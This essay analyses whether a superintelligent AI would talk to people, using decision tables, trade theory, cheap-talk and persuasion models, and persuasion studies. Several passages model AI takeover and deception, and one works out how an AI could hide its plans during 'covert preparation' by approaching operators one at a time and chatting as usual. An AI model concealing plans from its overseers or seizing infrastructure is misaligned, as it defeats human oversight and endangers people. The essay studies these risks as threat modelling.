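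The comparison can change as the AI grows stronger, as some invented figures show. Suppose the station's electricity is worth 100 to the AI. Early on, the operator has a 90% chance of agreeing, and the conversation has a downside of 5. An attempt to seize the station has only a 30% chance of success and a downside of 50, mostly because people might shut the AI down in response. Later, the AI has robots that can run the station without fail, and using them has a downside of 1.

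| Option | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the operator | 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 | 0.99 × 100 − 5 = 94 |
| Take over the station | 0.3 × 100 − 50 = −20 | 100 − 1 = 99 |
| Do without | 0 | 0 |

By the later stage, the AI is more persuasive, so it gains more from talking than before. It still stops talking, because its gain from taking over has grown even more. A superintelligence's skill at conversation is therefore little evidence that it would talk to people.

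### While it still needs people

A present-day AI that wanted to dominate the world would need people's labour, because technicians maintain the data centres it runs on and miners dig up the metals in its chips. It would need access to guarded places such as laboratories and control rooms. It would also need permission, since its owners decide whether to keep running it and governments could order them to stop. Without robots or weapons of its own, it could get little of this by force, and it would have to communicate with people even to blackmail them.

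*Liberty by Design*, a paper on the danger of human leaders using AI to seize power, points out that companies, governments and armies fail if people refuse to work for them. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under a direct order, so a commander planning a coup has to win them over first. A fully automated army would remove that obstacle for a commander or an AI.

People therefore lose their importance when machines can do their work, which may happen before or after one AI comes to dominate. An AI might disable every rival by cyberattack while people still ran all the power stations. If it could also stop the operators from going on strike together, it would be a singleton, but it would still have to talk to them, at least to give instructions. Alternatively, robots might take over the power stations while several AIs were still competing. The operators would then lose the bargaining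 power that the rivalry had given them.

An AI that needs people may still need to hide its plans from them. In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes a phase of "covert preparation", in which an AI conceals its plans until it is strong enough to carry them out openly. Anyone it tells could expose them. Suppose again that the AI needs one of ten operators, and that each would agree with probability 0.7, but that half of those who refuse would report the approach. If the AI asks all ten at once, somebody will almost certainly agree, but the chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. If it asks them one at a time and stops at the first yes, the chance of a report falls to about 18%. A good person model would reduce it further, because the AI could start with the operator most likely to agree.

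Secrecy of this kind rarely requires silence. If a commercial chatbot stopped answering, its owners would notice within minutes and start looking for the fault. Before it became dominant, an AI that depended on its owners' permission would do better to keep chatting as usual without mentioning its plans. It could also get help without telling anyone its plans, for example by ordering a machine part from a supplier who didn't know what it was for.

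### Why people don't trade with ants

Discussions of what happens after a superintelligence becomes dominant often compare people to ants. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes an interview in which Yudkowsky said that people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap want a skyscraper and don't take the ants into account, but aren't trying to kill them. A common reply to the suggestion that a powerful AI might trade with humanity is that humans don't trade with ants.

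Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade with Ants*, thinks this reply gives the wrong reason why people don't trade with ants, namely that people are strong and clever enough to take whatever ants have. Ants have almost nothing to take except dirt and a few crumbs. They would be valuable for the work they could do, which nobody can get by killing them. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue into a crack, look for smoke or leaks behind a wall, or keep other insects off crops. Farmers have used them for pest control since about the year 400.

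Grace estimates what such work would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 because the ants might want more than subsistence before they gave up foraging. She bases her estimate of how much they could carry on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a bread roll, which is about 50 grams. So the colony could keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

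The estimate is rough, and it ignores customers who might object to the ants. But it only has to show that the ants' work could be worth more than their food. Grace also chose a job in which ants have little advantage over people, and a colony that could clean the outside of a skyscraper would be worth far more.

According to Grace, people cannot trade with ants because they cannot tell them what to do or make them understand that they would be paid for it. Even with a shared language, ants might lack the necessary concepts, or the memory and stable identity to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. But both sides would gain if people could convey even a very simple message, such as that the ants in a house would get a plate of honey in the garden if they left.

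An AI and a human could communicate much better than humans and ants can. Grace argues that trade needs only a few shared ideas, even if a superintelligence has others that humans can't understand. "Go over there and we won't kill you" is a simple message, but it would be useful to ants. *Max H's Shortform* reverses the comparison for early chatbots, putting the AI in the ant's position. People paid OpenAI for access to ChatGPT, but nobody could pay the model itself to work harder, because it did not understand or enforce such a deal.

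Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI will probably at some point be able to do everything people do. She concludes that people will eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants could be to people. This need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and people might keep various niche uses for a while.

Her argument shows that a large difference in power does not by itself make trade pointless. It does less to show that trade would last, because ants would also have to keep their side of the bargain and their work would have to be cheaper than the alternatives. A cafeteria that paid its ants $5 a day would replace them with a robot that did the job for $4. People, unlike ants, can speak and keep promises, but their work might still cost more than the alternatives.

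A superintelligence could also use communication to give people orders instead of trading with them, which would be worse for them. Beekeepers get honey and pollination from bees without bargaining with them. They breed the bees, move the hives where they like, and replace the honey they take with sugar syrup. If bees understood English, beekeepers might pay them, or might find it easier to give them orders.

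### Trade with someone who can take

Economists use the theory of comparative advantage to argue that the weak remain useful to the strong. According to the theory, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, she spends 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 she would need to make the hamburgers herself. The AI spends 10 joules to get the video instead of 20.

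By the same figures, this might not protect her. The swap saves the AI 10 joules, but if it took the 10,000 joules that she was about to use on the video, it could make 500 videos. Trading is better for the AI only if it would lose more than 9,990 joules by taking her energy. It could lose far more than that before it dominates, because taking her energy might start a war that ends in its defeat, but it might lose almost nothing once nobody can resist.

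*Comparative Advantage and AI* explains that the theory assumes each party could be left alone, and shows that both can do at least as well by trading. The theory does not rule out that one party could do better by killing the other and taking their property. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* also argues that the conditions for mutual benefit would probably not hold with a superintelligence, which could take what it wanted or force people to produce it.

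Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, applies the point to an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light reach the Earth, so the AI would lose very little by leaving a gap. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Humanity offering to trade for the light would be like someone trying to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77. He might value an Oreo that highly and still refuse, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, the AI would accept a trade only if people used the sunlight to make something it valued more than anything it could make with that light itself.

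Yudkowsky assumes here that the AI wants as much energy as it can get, and defends this with a separate argument about how companies train AI to be persistent. An AI that wanted only a few gigawatts would have no motive to take the Earth's sunlight, but it would also have little reason to buy anything from people.

He says the theory also does not cover the European colonists in America, since the land could be worth more to them than the labour of the people who lived on it. The history fits the change from one stage to the other quite well. Colonists and Native Americans traded furs, tools and food for generations, but the colonists still took most of the land once they were strong enough.

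Even an AI that always paid people might not pay them enough to live on. In the hamburger example, it would give at most 20 joules for a video that took the person 10,000 joules to make, because it could make the video itself with 20. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that the theory of comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides share the gains. According to *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, wages for much human work could fall below what people need to survive. People still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

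Some economic arguments are more hopeful. Econlib gives the example of a radiologist who might keep her most difficult cases because the computing power AI would need for them could diagnose thousands of other scans. This is a good reason to employ people while computing power is scarce. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* adds that people are imperfect substitutes for AI and can specialise in what they do relatively well. It also predicts that people will control the wealth that automation creates, but they would not control it under a singleton AI.

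Governments might also protect people. If AI's owners could outbid everyone else for energy, people might be unable to afford even food, and one answer is that governments would impose taxes or limits. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that this answer relies on politics rather than comparative advantage. Nobody could impose such limits on a singleton AI.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares reject the idea of people as lasting trading partners in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Dineen's summary for a university course, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, they compare people with horses, which humans once fed and looked after. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that almost no problem has a best solution that includes humans. A chess player with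 a computer now plays worse than the computer alone, and doctors who work with AI often diagnose less accurately than the AI alone. A superintelligence that wanted a variety of opinions could design many different minds, which would disagree more than people do and use less energy.

Chess supports both this argument and Grace's. In the mid-2000s, people working with chess programs could still beat programs that played alone, even though the programs were already stronger than nearly everyone. That advantage ended when the programs improved. Work that involves many kinds of skill might take longer to follow the same course, but it is hard to see why it never would.

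Even if a singleton AI had work for people, it might not trade with them. *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade* imagines a dictator who owns the banana farms and building firms of a small archipelago and wants to build as much as possible. His builders have to eat, so he must decide who grows bananas and who builds. He can use comparative advantage to assign the islanders, then order them to work without trading with them. An AI in his position would have a reason to speak to each worker, but it would not need to hear much in reply.

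### People as something to study

People might also be useful as a source of knowledge. Dekan's *AI Needs Us?* argues that a superintelligence that wanted to learn as much as possible would have to preserve humanity, because no model of people could replace them.

The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces some piece of data. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the results of a million coin tosses usually need a program about as long as the full list. Dekan suggests that a human life may be more like the coin tosses, so a complete description would be about as long as the life. Society may also be "computationally irreducible", physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome nobody can find without going through every step. Chaos would make prediction even harder. The AI would therefore have to watch real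 people to learn what they do.

The singleton could try to run a complete simulation instead of talking to people, but Dekan raises an ethical problem from the novels of Iain M. Banks. Simulated people who were realistic enough to be useful might be conscious, in which case switching them off would kill them. This would restrain only an AI that cared about simulated people for their own sake.

One reader replied that the same argument could justify using the atoms in people's bodies to build computers. An AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would keep building bigger computers to calculate more digits of pi, since the only way to learn them is to compute them. Dekan answered that a superintelligence would rather study complex things than simple ones.

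Pi is indeed simple by Kolmogorov's measure, since a short program can print as many of its digits as anyone wants. But random noise is the most complex thing by that measure, so an AI that ranked its subjects this way would prefer television static to human history. To favour people, it would need some other standard of what is interesting. Another reader pointed out that the AI could probably create things that met any such standard better than people do, since nobody designed humanity to be interesting.

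Yudkowsky and Soares develop this reply in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, using an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it specifically liked human symmetry, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using few resources. Hens are the most efficient way to produce eggs, but farmers still bred them to lay faster and kept them in terrible conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI company xAI overlooks this problem when it hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would look after people. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they suggest that an AI that valued humanity as part of its own history might be satisfied with a record, such as brains preserved "in amber" or a file listing where everyone's atoms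 had been.

A superintelligence may not be curious in the human sense. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also from the supplement, explains that an AI can decide what to investigate by calculating the value of information, meaning how much better its decisions would be if it knew the answer. Suppose the AI can build its own generator, which is worth 10, or rely on the operator, which is worth 30 if she stays in her job and nothing if she leaves. If it thinks she will stay with probability 0.4, relying on her is worth 12 on average. If it could find out first, it would rely on her if she was going to stay and build the generator otherwise. That is worth 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18 on average, so the answer is worth 18 − 12 = 6. The answer is worth less if the AI already knows her well. If its person model puts the probability at 0.99, relying on her is worth 29.7 and finding out first is worth 29.8,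 so the answer is worth only 0.1.

The argument is more plausible if the AI needs people to check its simulations. A third reader agreed that an AI would need some real people to calibrate its simulations, and suggested it might want them to predict other civilisations it could meet in space and the AIs those civilisations had built. The reader thought the AI could dispense with people once the simulations were good enough. Dekan doubted that they ever would be, and the reader answered that even a working simulation would need the originals to verify it. Since people and societies keep changing, the AI might well want to go on checking, but it could do this with a sample rather than all eight billion people.

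It could also study people without talking to them. An ornithologist learns more about how birds behave by watching from a hide than by walking up to the nest. People who knew that an AI was studying them would act differently, and after years of conversation with it, their opinions would partly reflect its own. The reader who raised calibration also imagined real people on thousands of planets where the sky is fake beyond a certain distance, as in the film *The Truman Show*. Such an experiment would fail if anyone told them the sky was fake. The AI would have a reason to talk only when it wanted something it couldn't learn by observing, such as a childhood memory that the operator had never mentioned to anyone, or her reaction to being spoken to.

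### Silence after it has won

An AI that dominates the world and has robots to do its work no longer needs secrecy to protect itself. It may stay silent simply because nothing prompts it to speak. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence's resources shouldn't be measured in goods and services, because in the long run it is limited only by the available matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. Nothing the operator could offer would change those limits much.

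Talking might still have some small uses. Grace notes that even a creature without skills can sometimes be helpful by moving out of the way. If the AI planned to flood a valley, it could broadcast a warning with almost no effort. If the inhabitants might otherwise damage the dam by accident, the AI would benefit if the warning made them leave. If they would drown without damaging anything, an AI that did not care about them would gain nothing by warning them. The warning would also give them time to attack the dam.

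People might also be useful as a backup. If a fault stopped every robot at once, the operator could still restart the turbines, provided the AI had taught her how. But the AI could instead keep spare machines of several designs, which would not need food while idle.

Talking to everyone on Earth would take very little of a singleton AI's resources, so it would do so for even a slight benefit, provided that the benefit exists and no alternative is better. Yudkowsky's example of Arnault applies here as well. Arnault can easily afford $77 for a biscuit, but his wealth does not give him a reason to buy it.

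## Could people believe what it told them?

An AI that wants the turbines kept running could also try to convince the operator that this is best for her town. If it succeeded, it would not have to pay or force her. But she would know that it had aims of its own, so if she were sensible, she would believe it only if she had a reason to. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker with its own aims if both reason well.

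### What a biased speaker can credibly say

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send and the listener cannot check them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a speaker who knows more than a listener whose decision affects them both. If their interests differ, the speaker cannot credibly report exactly what it knows, only which of several ranges the truth lies in. These ranges become fewer and wider as their interests move apart.

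Suppose the AI knows what share of the station's output the town can spare this winter, a number between 0 and 1, and the operator thinks every value is equally likely. She wants to give the AI exactly that share, but the AI always wants 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share she gives and the share that side wants. If she believed any number the AI named, it would add 0.1 to the truth. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the AI would add more, and soon she could learn nothing from an exact figure.

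The AI can still credibly tell her whether the share is below or above some value *c*. If it says "low", she gives the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. If it says "high", she gives the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. The messages are credible if the AI would be equally happy with either response when the share is exactly *c*, because it will then prefer to say "low" for smaller shares and "high" for larger ones. When the share is *c*, the AI wants her to give *c* + 0.1, so that amount must be halfway between her two responses. This gives *c* + 0.1 = *c*/2 + 0.25, so *c* = 0.3, and she gives 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". For example, if the town can spare 0.2, the AI wants her to give 0.3 and truthfully says "low", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

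A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the general rule for this case, which puts the line at 0.5 − 2*b* for a bias of *b*. At a bias of 0.25 or more, there is no lower range, and she can learn nothing from what the AI says. According to Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), each range has to be 4*b* wider than the one below it, so three ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if *b* is less than 1/12, or about 0.083. With a bias of 0.1, the AI can therefore send at most two distinct messages that she can believe.

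Her distrust hurts the AI as well. With two messages, its average loss is about 0.041. If it could bind itself to report the exact share, she would believe it, and its loss would be 0.01. An AI whose aims are close to hers therefore has a selfish reason to want to be trustworthy.

In this model the operator knows the AI's bias and how it chooses its messages. Someone dealing with a singleton AI might not know either. If she suspected that it wanted all the electricity, regardless of how much the town could spare, she would have no reason to listen. Communication can also fail when their interests agree. If she has decided to ignore the AI, it has no reason to make its messages informative, so she has no reason to start listening.

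A speaker that always wants the same thing can sometimes be believed about something it doesn't care about. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take one but doesn't care which. The seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an AI that offered the operator either a hospital or a flood wall could credibly tell her which would do more for her town. Its advice might become worthless if it had even a slight preference, for instance because the wall needed less concrete.

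She would be better off with rival AIs. She could ask two of them how much the town could spare, and shut the station down if their answers differed. If both strongly wanted to avoid a shutdown, neither could gain by being the only one to lie, although they could still agree on a lie. Under a singleton AI, she could only ask another copy of the same AI.

### Persuasion without lies

A speaker can also persuade a rational listener without saying anything false. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report whatever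 he finds.

An investigation that always revealed the truth would get the prosecutor 30 convictions out of 100. He can do better with one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An implicated defendant is then guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The investigation doesn't help her, because she decides 70 cases correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone.

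The prosecutor succeeds only because he cannot misreport the result. If he could, his words would be cheap talk and the judge would go on acquitting everyone. No court could make a singleton AI report honestly. But it might not have to report anything, because it could decide what people could find out for themselves. For example, it could install the power station's gas detectors and leave the operator to read them. She would not have to rely on the AI's report, but the AI would have chosen how often the detectors gave a false alarm.

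Kamenica (2019) explains that the theory applies to listeners who understand how the information was produced and respond to it rationally. The judge knows exactly how often the investigation implicates the innocent, but the operator may not know how often her detectors are wrong. If she believed every alarm, the AI could mislead her much more than the prosecutor misleads the judge. She may not even know what the possibilities are. *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion of how the theory applies to persuasive AI, includes the objection that defining all the possible states of the world is practically impossible in most cases.

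A person model would help a speaker persuade people even if the speaker never lied. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and half of all judges convict when guilt is at least 50% likely, while the other half convict only when it is at least 90% likely. A prosecutor who doesn't know which kind of judge he faces does best with an investigation strict enough to convince both, and wins a third of his cases. If he knows, he can tailor the investigation to the judge and win 60% of cases before lenient judges and a third before strict ones, or 47% on average.

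### How persuasive AI is today

Real listeners do not calculate like the judge, so researchers have tested how much AI can change their minds. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents of each kind received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when they debated a person who did not have it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

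In the study, GPT-4 with personal information beat the human debaters, but the information may not be the reason. Salvi and colleagues reported a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026). The *P* value for the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal information is 0.07, not 0.04 as first published, so the difference is not statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't clearly show, as it had seemed to, that knowing a few facts about people makes an AI more persuasive.

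A far larger study suggests that personalisation adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. Without personalisation, the models moved opinion by 8.5 points on average. Personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method of personalising added more than one point.

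Other choices had larger effects. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. For open models, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best, and sending that reply added 2.3 points. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained much of the difference in persuasion between conditions, but the claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

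When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so lying does not seem to be what persuaded people. An AI that knew enough true facts might therefore lose little by being honest, though it could still choose only the facts that helped its case.

Some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They also held a persuasion tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth, and hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in opinion compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

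| Who did the persuading | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

None of the human persuaders reliably did better than AI. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

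The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

The participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with the participant's sense that the persuader had made things up. Unlike the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model, they didn't discount everything they heard by the speaker's bias. But nobody had told them whether their partner was a human or an AI, and they had little to lose by being wrong. The operator would know she was dealing with the AI that ruled her, and might be much more suspicious.

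AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the conversations that the researchers followed up five to ten months later. The effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. A singleton AI could talk to people every day, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations keep the effect going.

These results suggest that an AI can persuade people without knowing much about them, but they don't show how much a good person model would add. In the 2025 study, the models received only a participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, sometimes with nine background facts. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that studies of personalisation disagree partly because researchers mean different things by it. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals personalised for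 the wrong sort of recipient did worse than generic ones in both experiments. So an AI with a person model as inaccurate as today's digital twins might sometimes persuade better without it.

### What could make its words credible

A cautious operator would want a better reason to believe the AI than how convincing it sounded. It could tell her things she can check. If it says that a bearing is overheating, she can touch the casing. If it says that a new control program can never open two valves at once, it can give her a formal proof that a simple program can check. Whether the proof is valid doesn't depend on the AI's goals, or on whether it has rivals or can be punished.

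She would still need a computer that the AI hadn't tampered with, and the proof covers only the program she was shown. It doesn't show that the station is running that program, or that opening two valves is the danger she should worry about. The AI could also mislead her by choosing which true things to prove.

She can sometimes learn from what the AI does not prove. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which speakers can withhold information but not lie. Suppose the AI wants as much electricity as possible and could prove what share the town can spare. If the share were 0.9, the AI would prove that figure. Silence would suggest a lower share, so at 0.8 the AI would also do better to prove the figure than to stay silent. The same reasoning applies to each lower share, until silence means that the town can spare nothing.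 This works only if she knows what the AI can prove. With a superintelligence she would usually have to guess, and silence could mean that it had no proof.

Promises are harder to check because they concern what the AI will do later. A record of kept promises gives her some evidence, and the AI has a motive to protect that record while it needs her. Suppose her cooperation is worth 10 a year to the AI, and breaking a promise would gain it 50 once but end her cooperation. If each year there is a 90% chance that it will still need her the next, her future cooperation is worth 10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 90. That is more than 50, so the AI keeps its promise. If robots may soon replace her and the chance is only 50%, her future cooperation is worth 10, so the AI gains more by breaking the promise and does so.

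She may therefore learn almost nothing from a perfect record about what the AI will do once it has the robots. A patient, dishonest AI would have kept all its promises until then, just as an honest one would. If she started out thinking the two equally likely, she should still think so after a thousand kept promises. She would do better to ask for payment in small instalments, so that the AI never had much to gain by cheating her. But this would stop working once the AI no longer needed what she was selling.

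The AI could also make a sacrifice that would be too great for a dishonest AI. While it still had rivals, it might let the town keep control of a generator that the AI badly needed, so that the town could retaliate if the AI broke its word. Such sacrifices would be much harder for a singleton to make. Building the town a hospital would take almost none of its resources, so a dishonest AI could do it just as easily. A switch that could shut the whole AI down would be convincing if the AI really couldn't disable it, but an AI that someone else could shut down would no longer be a singleton.

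The singleton could still limit its own options in small ways. If it dismantled its robots at the power station, it would need the operator until it had built new ones. Until then, she could rely on it to keep her willing to work.

Threats are easier to believe than promises. The AI could cut off a town's water for an hour to show that it can. But a threat works only if the person threatened also believes the AI will leave the water on if she obeys, and that is a promise.

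Some speakers are averse to lying, whether or not anyone can punish them. In the electricity example, the most the AI can gain by exaggerating to an operator who believes it is 0.01, so any fixed aversion to lying that outweighed this gain would keep it honest. An AI that wanted 0.5 more than the town could spare would gain up to 0.25, so its aversion would have to be 25 times as strong. Such an aversion could remain even after the AI had no rivals. But the operator could not see it, and a dishonest AI would claim to have it too. Her best evidence might come from people who had examined and tested the AI before it became dominant, while they could still check its answers against something it didn't control.

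## Would an agent that cared about people speak to them or stay silent?

Suppose the people who tested the AI were right to trust it, and it cares about the power station operator for her own sake. She would have little to fear from it, but it still might not talk to her, because help from something so powerful could take over her life even if every piece of advice was kind and correct. Silence has dangers too, because she would live in a world that the AI ran, with nobody to explain it to her.

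### Help that does too much

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) approaches the problem through the law. Courts usually follow earlier decisions, although later judges often know more, so they will decide some cases badly. Yudkowsky had thought courts followed precedent merely out of respect for the past, until he learned that it lets people predict what courts will do and plan their lives accordingly.

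He thinks something similar is true of help. Human helpers can't foresee much, so they always leave something for the other person to do, but some parents still do so much that their children never become capable. A child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund still has things to do, but may not have enough reason to do them. A superintelligence could go much further. It could make the operator's life turn out the same whatever she did, or she could come to rely on it so much that she stopped trying.

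The AI might deal with her reliance by pretending it would not rescue her and then rescuing her anyway. Yudkowsky says this did not work very well for the American central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke. A superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but he objects to the deception itself. People want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do, and an AI that cared about them would respect that.

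He shows how help can break the link between effort and outcome by imagining an AI that foresees you will earn $999,750 on your own. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. On one view, you made 99.975% of the money yourself. On another, your work didn't affect how much you ended up with, because if you had been going to do none, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the whole million.

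On the second view, an AI that gave you a million dollars no matter what you did would help you far more but control you less.

| What you earn yourself | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI always gives $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

With the fixed gift, every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer, but with the top-up, earning more leaves you no richer. A welfare benefit has the same effect if it falls by a dollar for every dollar the recipient earns.

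Someone who holds the first view can reply that the AI hands over $250 and leaves, so if you then stop working, you have only $250. The second view assumes that the AI would have predicted this. Suppose it pays you in January, and in March you fall in love and quit your job, so you earn $200,000 that year. An AI that foresaw this would have given you $800,000. One that didn't would have given you $250, and you would bear the consequences of quitting. So you have more control over your life when the AI is worse at predicting you.

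Yudkowsky also considers the objection that the second view depends on an AI's reasoning as well as its actions. If the AI gave you a million because it wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750, that would be control under the second view, even though you received the same gift. He accepts this, since someone who wants to make her own fortune cares how she gets it, unlike someone who wants a cure for cancer and doesn't mind who finds it. A commenter on the essay suggested the simpler test of what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. An AI that aimed at exactly $1,999,750 would have given you more if you had been going to earn less, while an AI that gives everyone a million would have given you the same amount.

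### Gods and gravity

Yudkowsky expects people to pray to anything that resembles a god. But nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because people know how gravity works and that it has no exceptions. They use it for their own purposes instead. He therefore suggests that an AI could give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to use, and otherwise leave them alone. He could not think of a less "poisonous" way to help people, though he allowed that a better one might exist.

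One commenter wanted the AI to prevent only the worst harms, such as accidental death, illness and asteroid strikes. Another compared the proposal with unemployment benefit, and preferred a fixed sum for a fixed number of weeks to having a well-meaning official decide how much each person deserves or how to improve them.

Yudkowsky had already described such an AI in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). The AI sets up a world that works by better rules, then fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanishes when people no longer need it. He connects this picture with his individualism, since his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. But he thinks programmers should have an AI work out what humanity would want on reflection, an idea he calls coherent extrapolated volition, rather than build in his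 own preference for a silent one, so people might turn out to want an AI that talks.

Bostrom imagines a singleton that its inhabitants would hardly notice, but it would stay in power. It would enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and might increase the variety of life under its rule if that served its goals. Yudkowsky's AI would eventually leave, and then nothing would prevent someone from building a rival, unless the rules could enforce themselves like the moral code in Bostrom's definition. A singleton AI can therefore stay silent indefinitely, but it would stop being a singleton if it left.

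### A silent AI can still meddle

An AI that never spoke to the operator could still run her life. It could delay her train so that she missed an accident, or draw her doctor's attention to a shadow on a scan, and she would think she had been lucky. If the AI did this for everyone, people would also learn false lessons from experience. For example, if it secretly repaired a badly designed dam every spring, the engineers would conclude that the design was sound and use it again.

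Whether an AI talks to people is a separate question from whether it makes exceptions for them. It could talk to people and still treat them all alike, as a court does when it publishes its judgments.

| | Same rules for everyone | Decides case by case |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Its rules work like laws of nature | It arranges what people take for luck |
| Speaks | It publishes its rules and explains them | People ask it for advice and favours |

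Yudkowsky's argument is mainly against deciding case by case, but it also counts against some kinds of speech, since good advice depends on who is asking. If the AI tells the operator which job to take, it is steering her much as it would by delaying her train, though she knows about the advice and can refuse it. If it tells her what will happen when she opens a valve, it is more like a reference book, and she can use the answer for whatever she wants.

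How much a caring AI has to say to people also depends on how much it decides for them. An AI that only gives advice has to talk, but one that only prevents wars and plagues could do most of its work without telling anybody. In principle, an AI that made every important decision for everyone could do the same.

### What people would miss

The plainest reason to speak is that people may need information to run their own lives. Suppose the AI notices that the operator has early cancer. It could say nothing and let her die, or cure her in her sleep. If it tells her, she can choose between treatments, or decide to see her children before she starts one. Yudkowsky cites people's wish to steer their own lives as a reason not to meddle, but here it is also a reason for the AI to speak.

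People would also want to understand the rules. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* pointed out that the improvements people want are not as simple as gravity. "Nobody suffers against their will" is short, but it is unclear whether it covers a broken heart or an exam that someone now regrets taking. If only an intelligent mind can apply the rule, then an alien mind, even if friendly, effectively controls the world. The commenter thought such an AI should perhaps seem like a person, at least at first, because human brains are good at reasoning about people.

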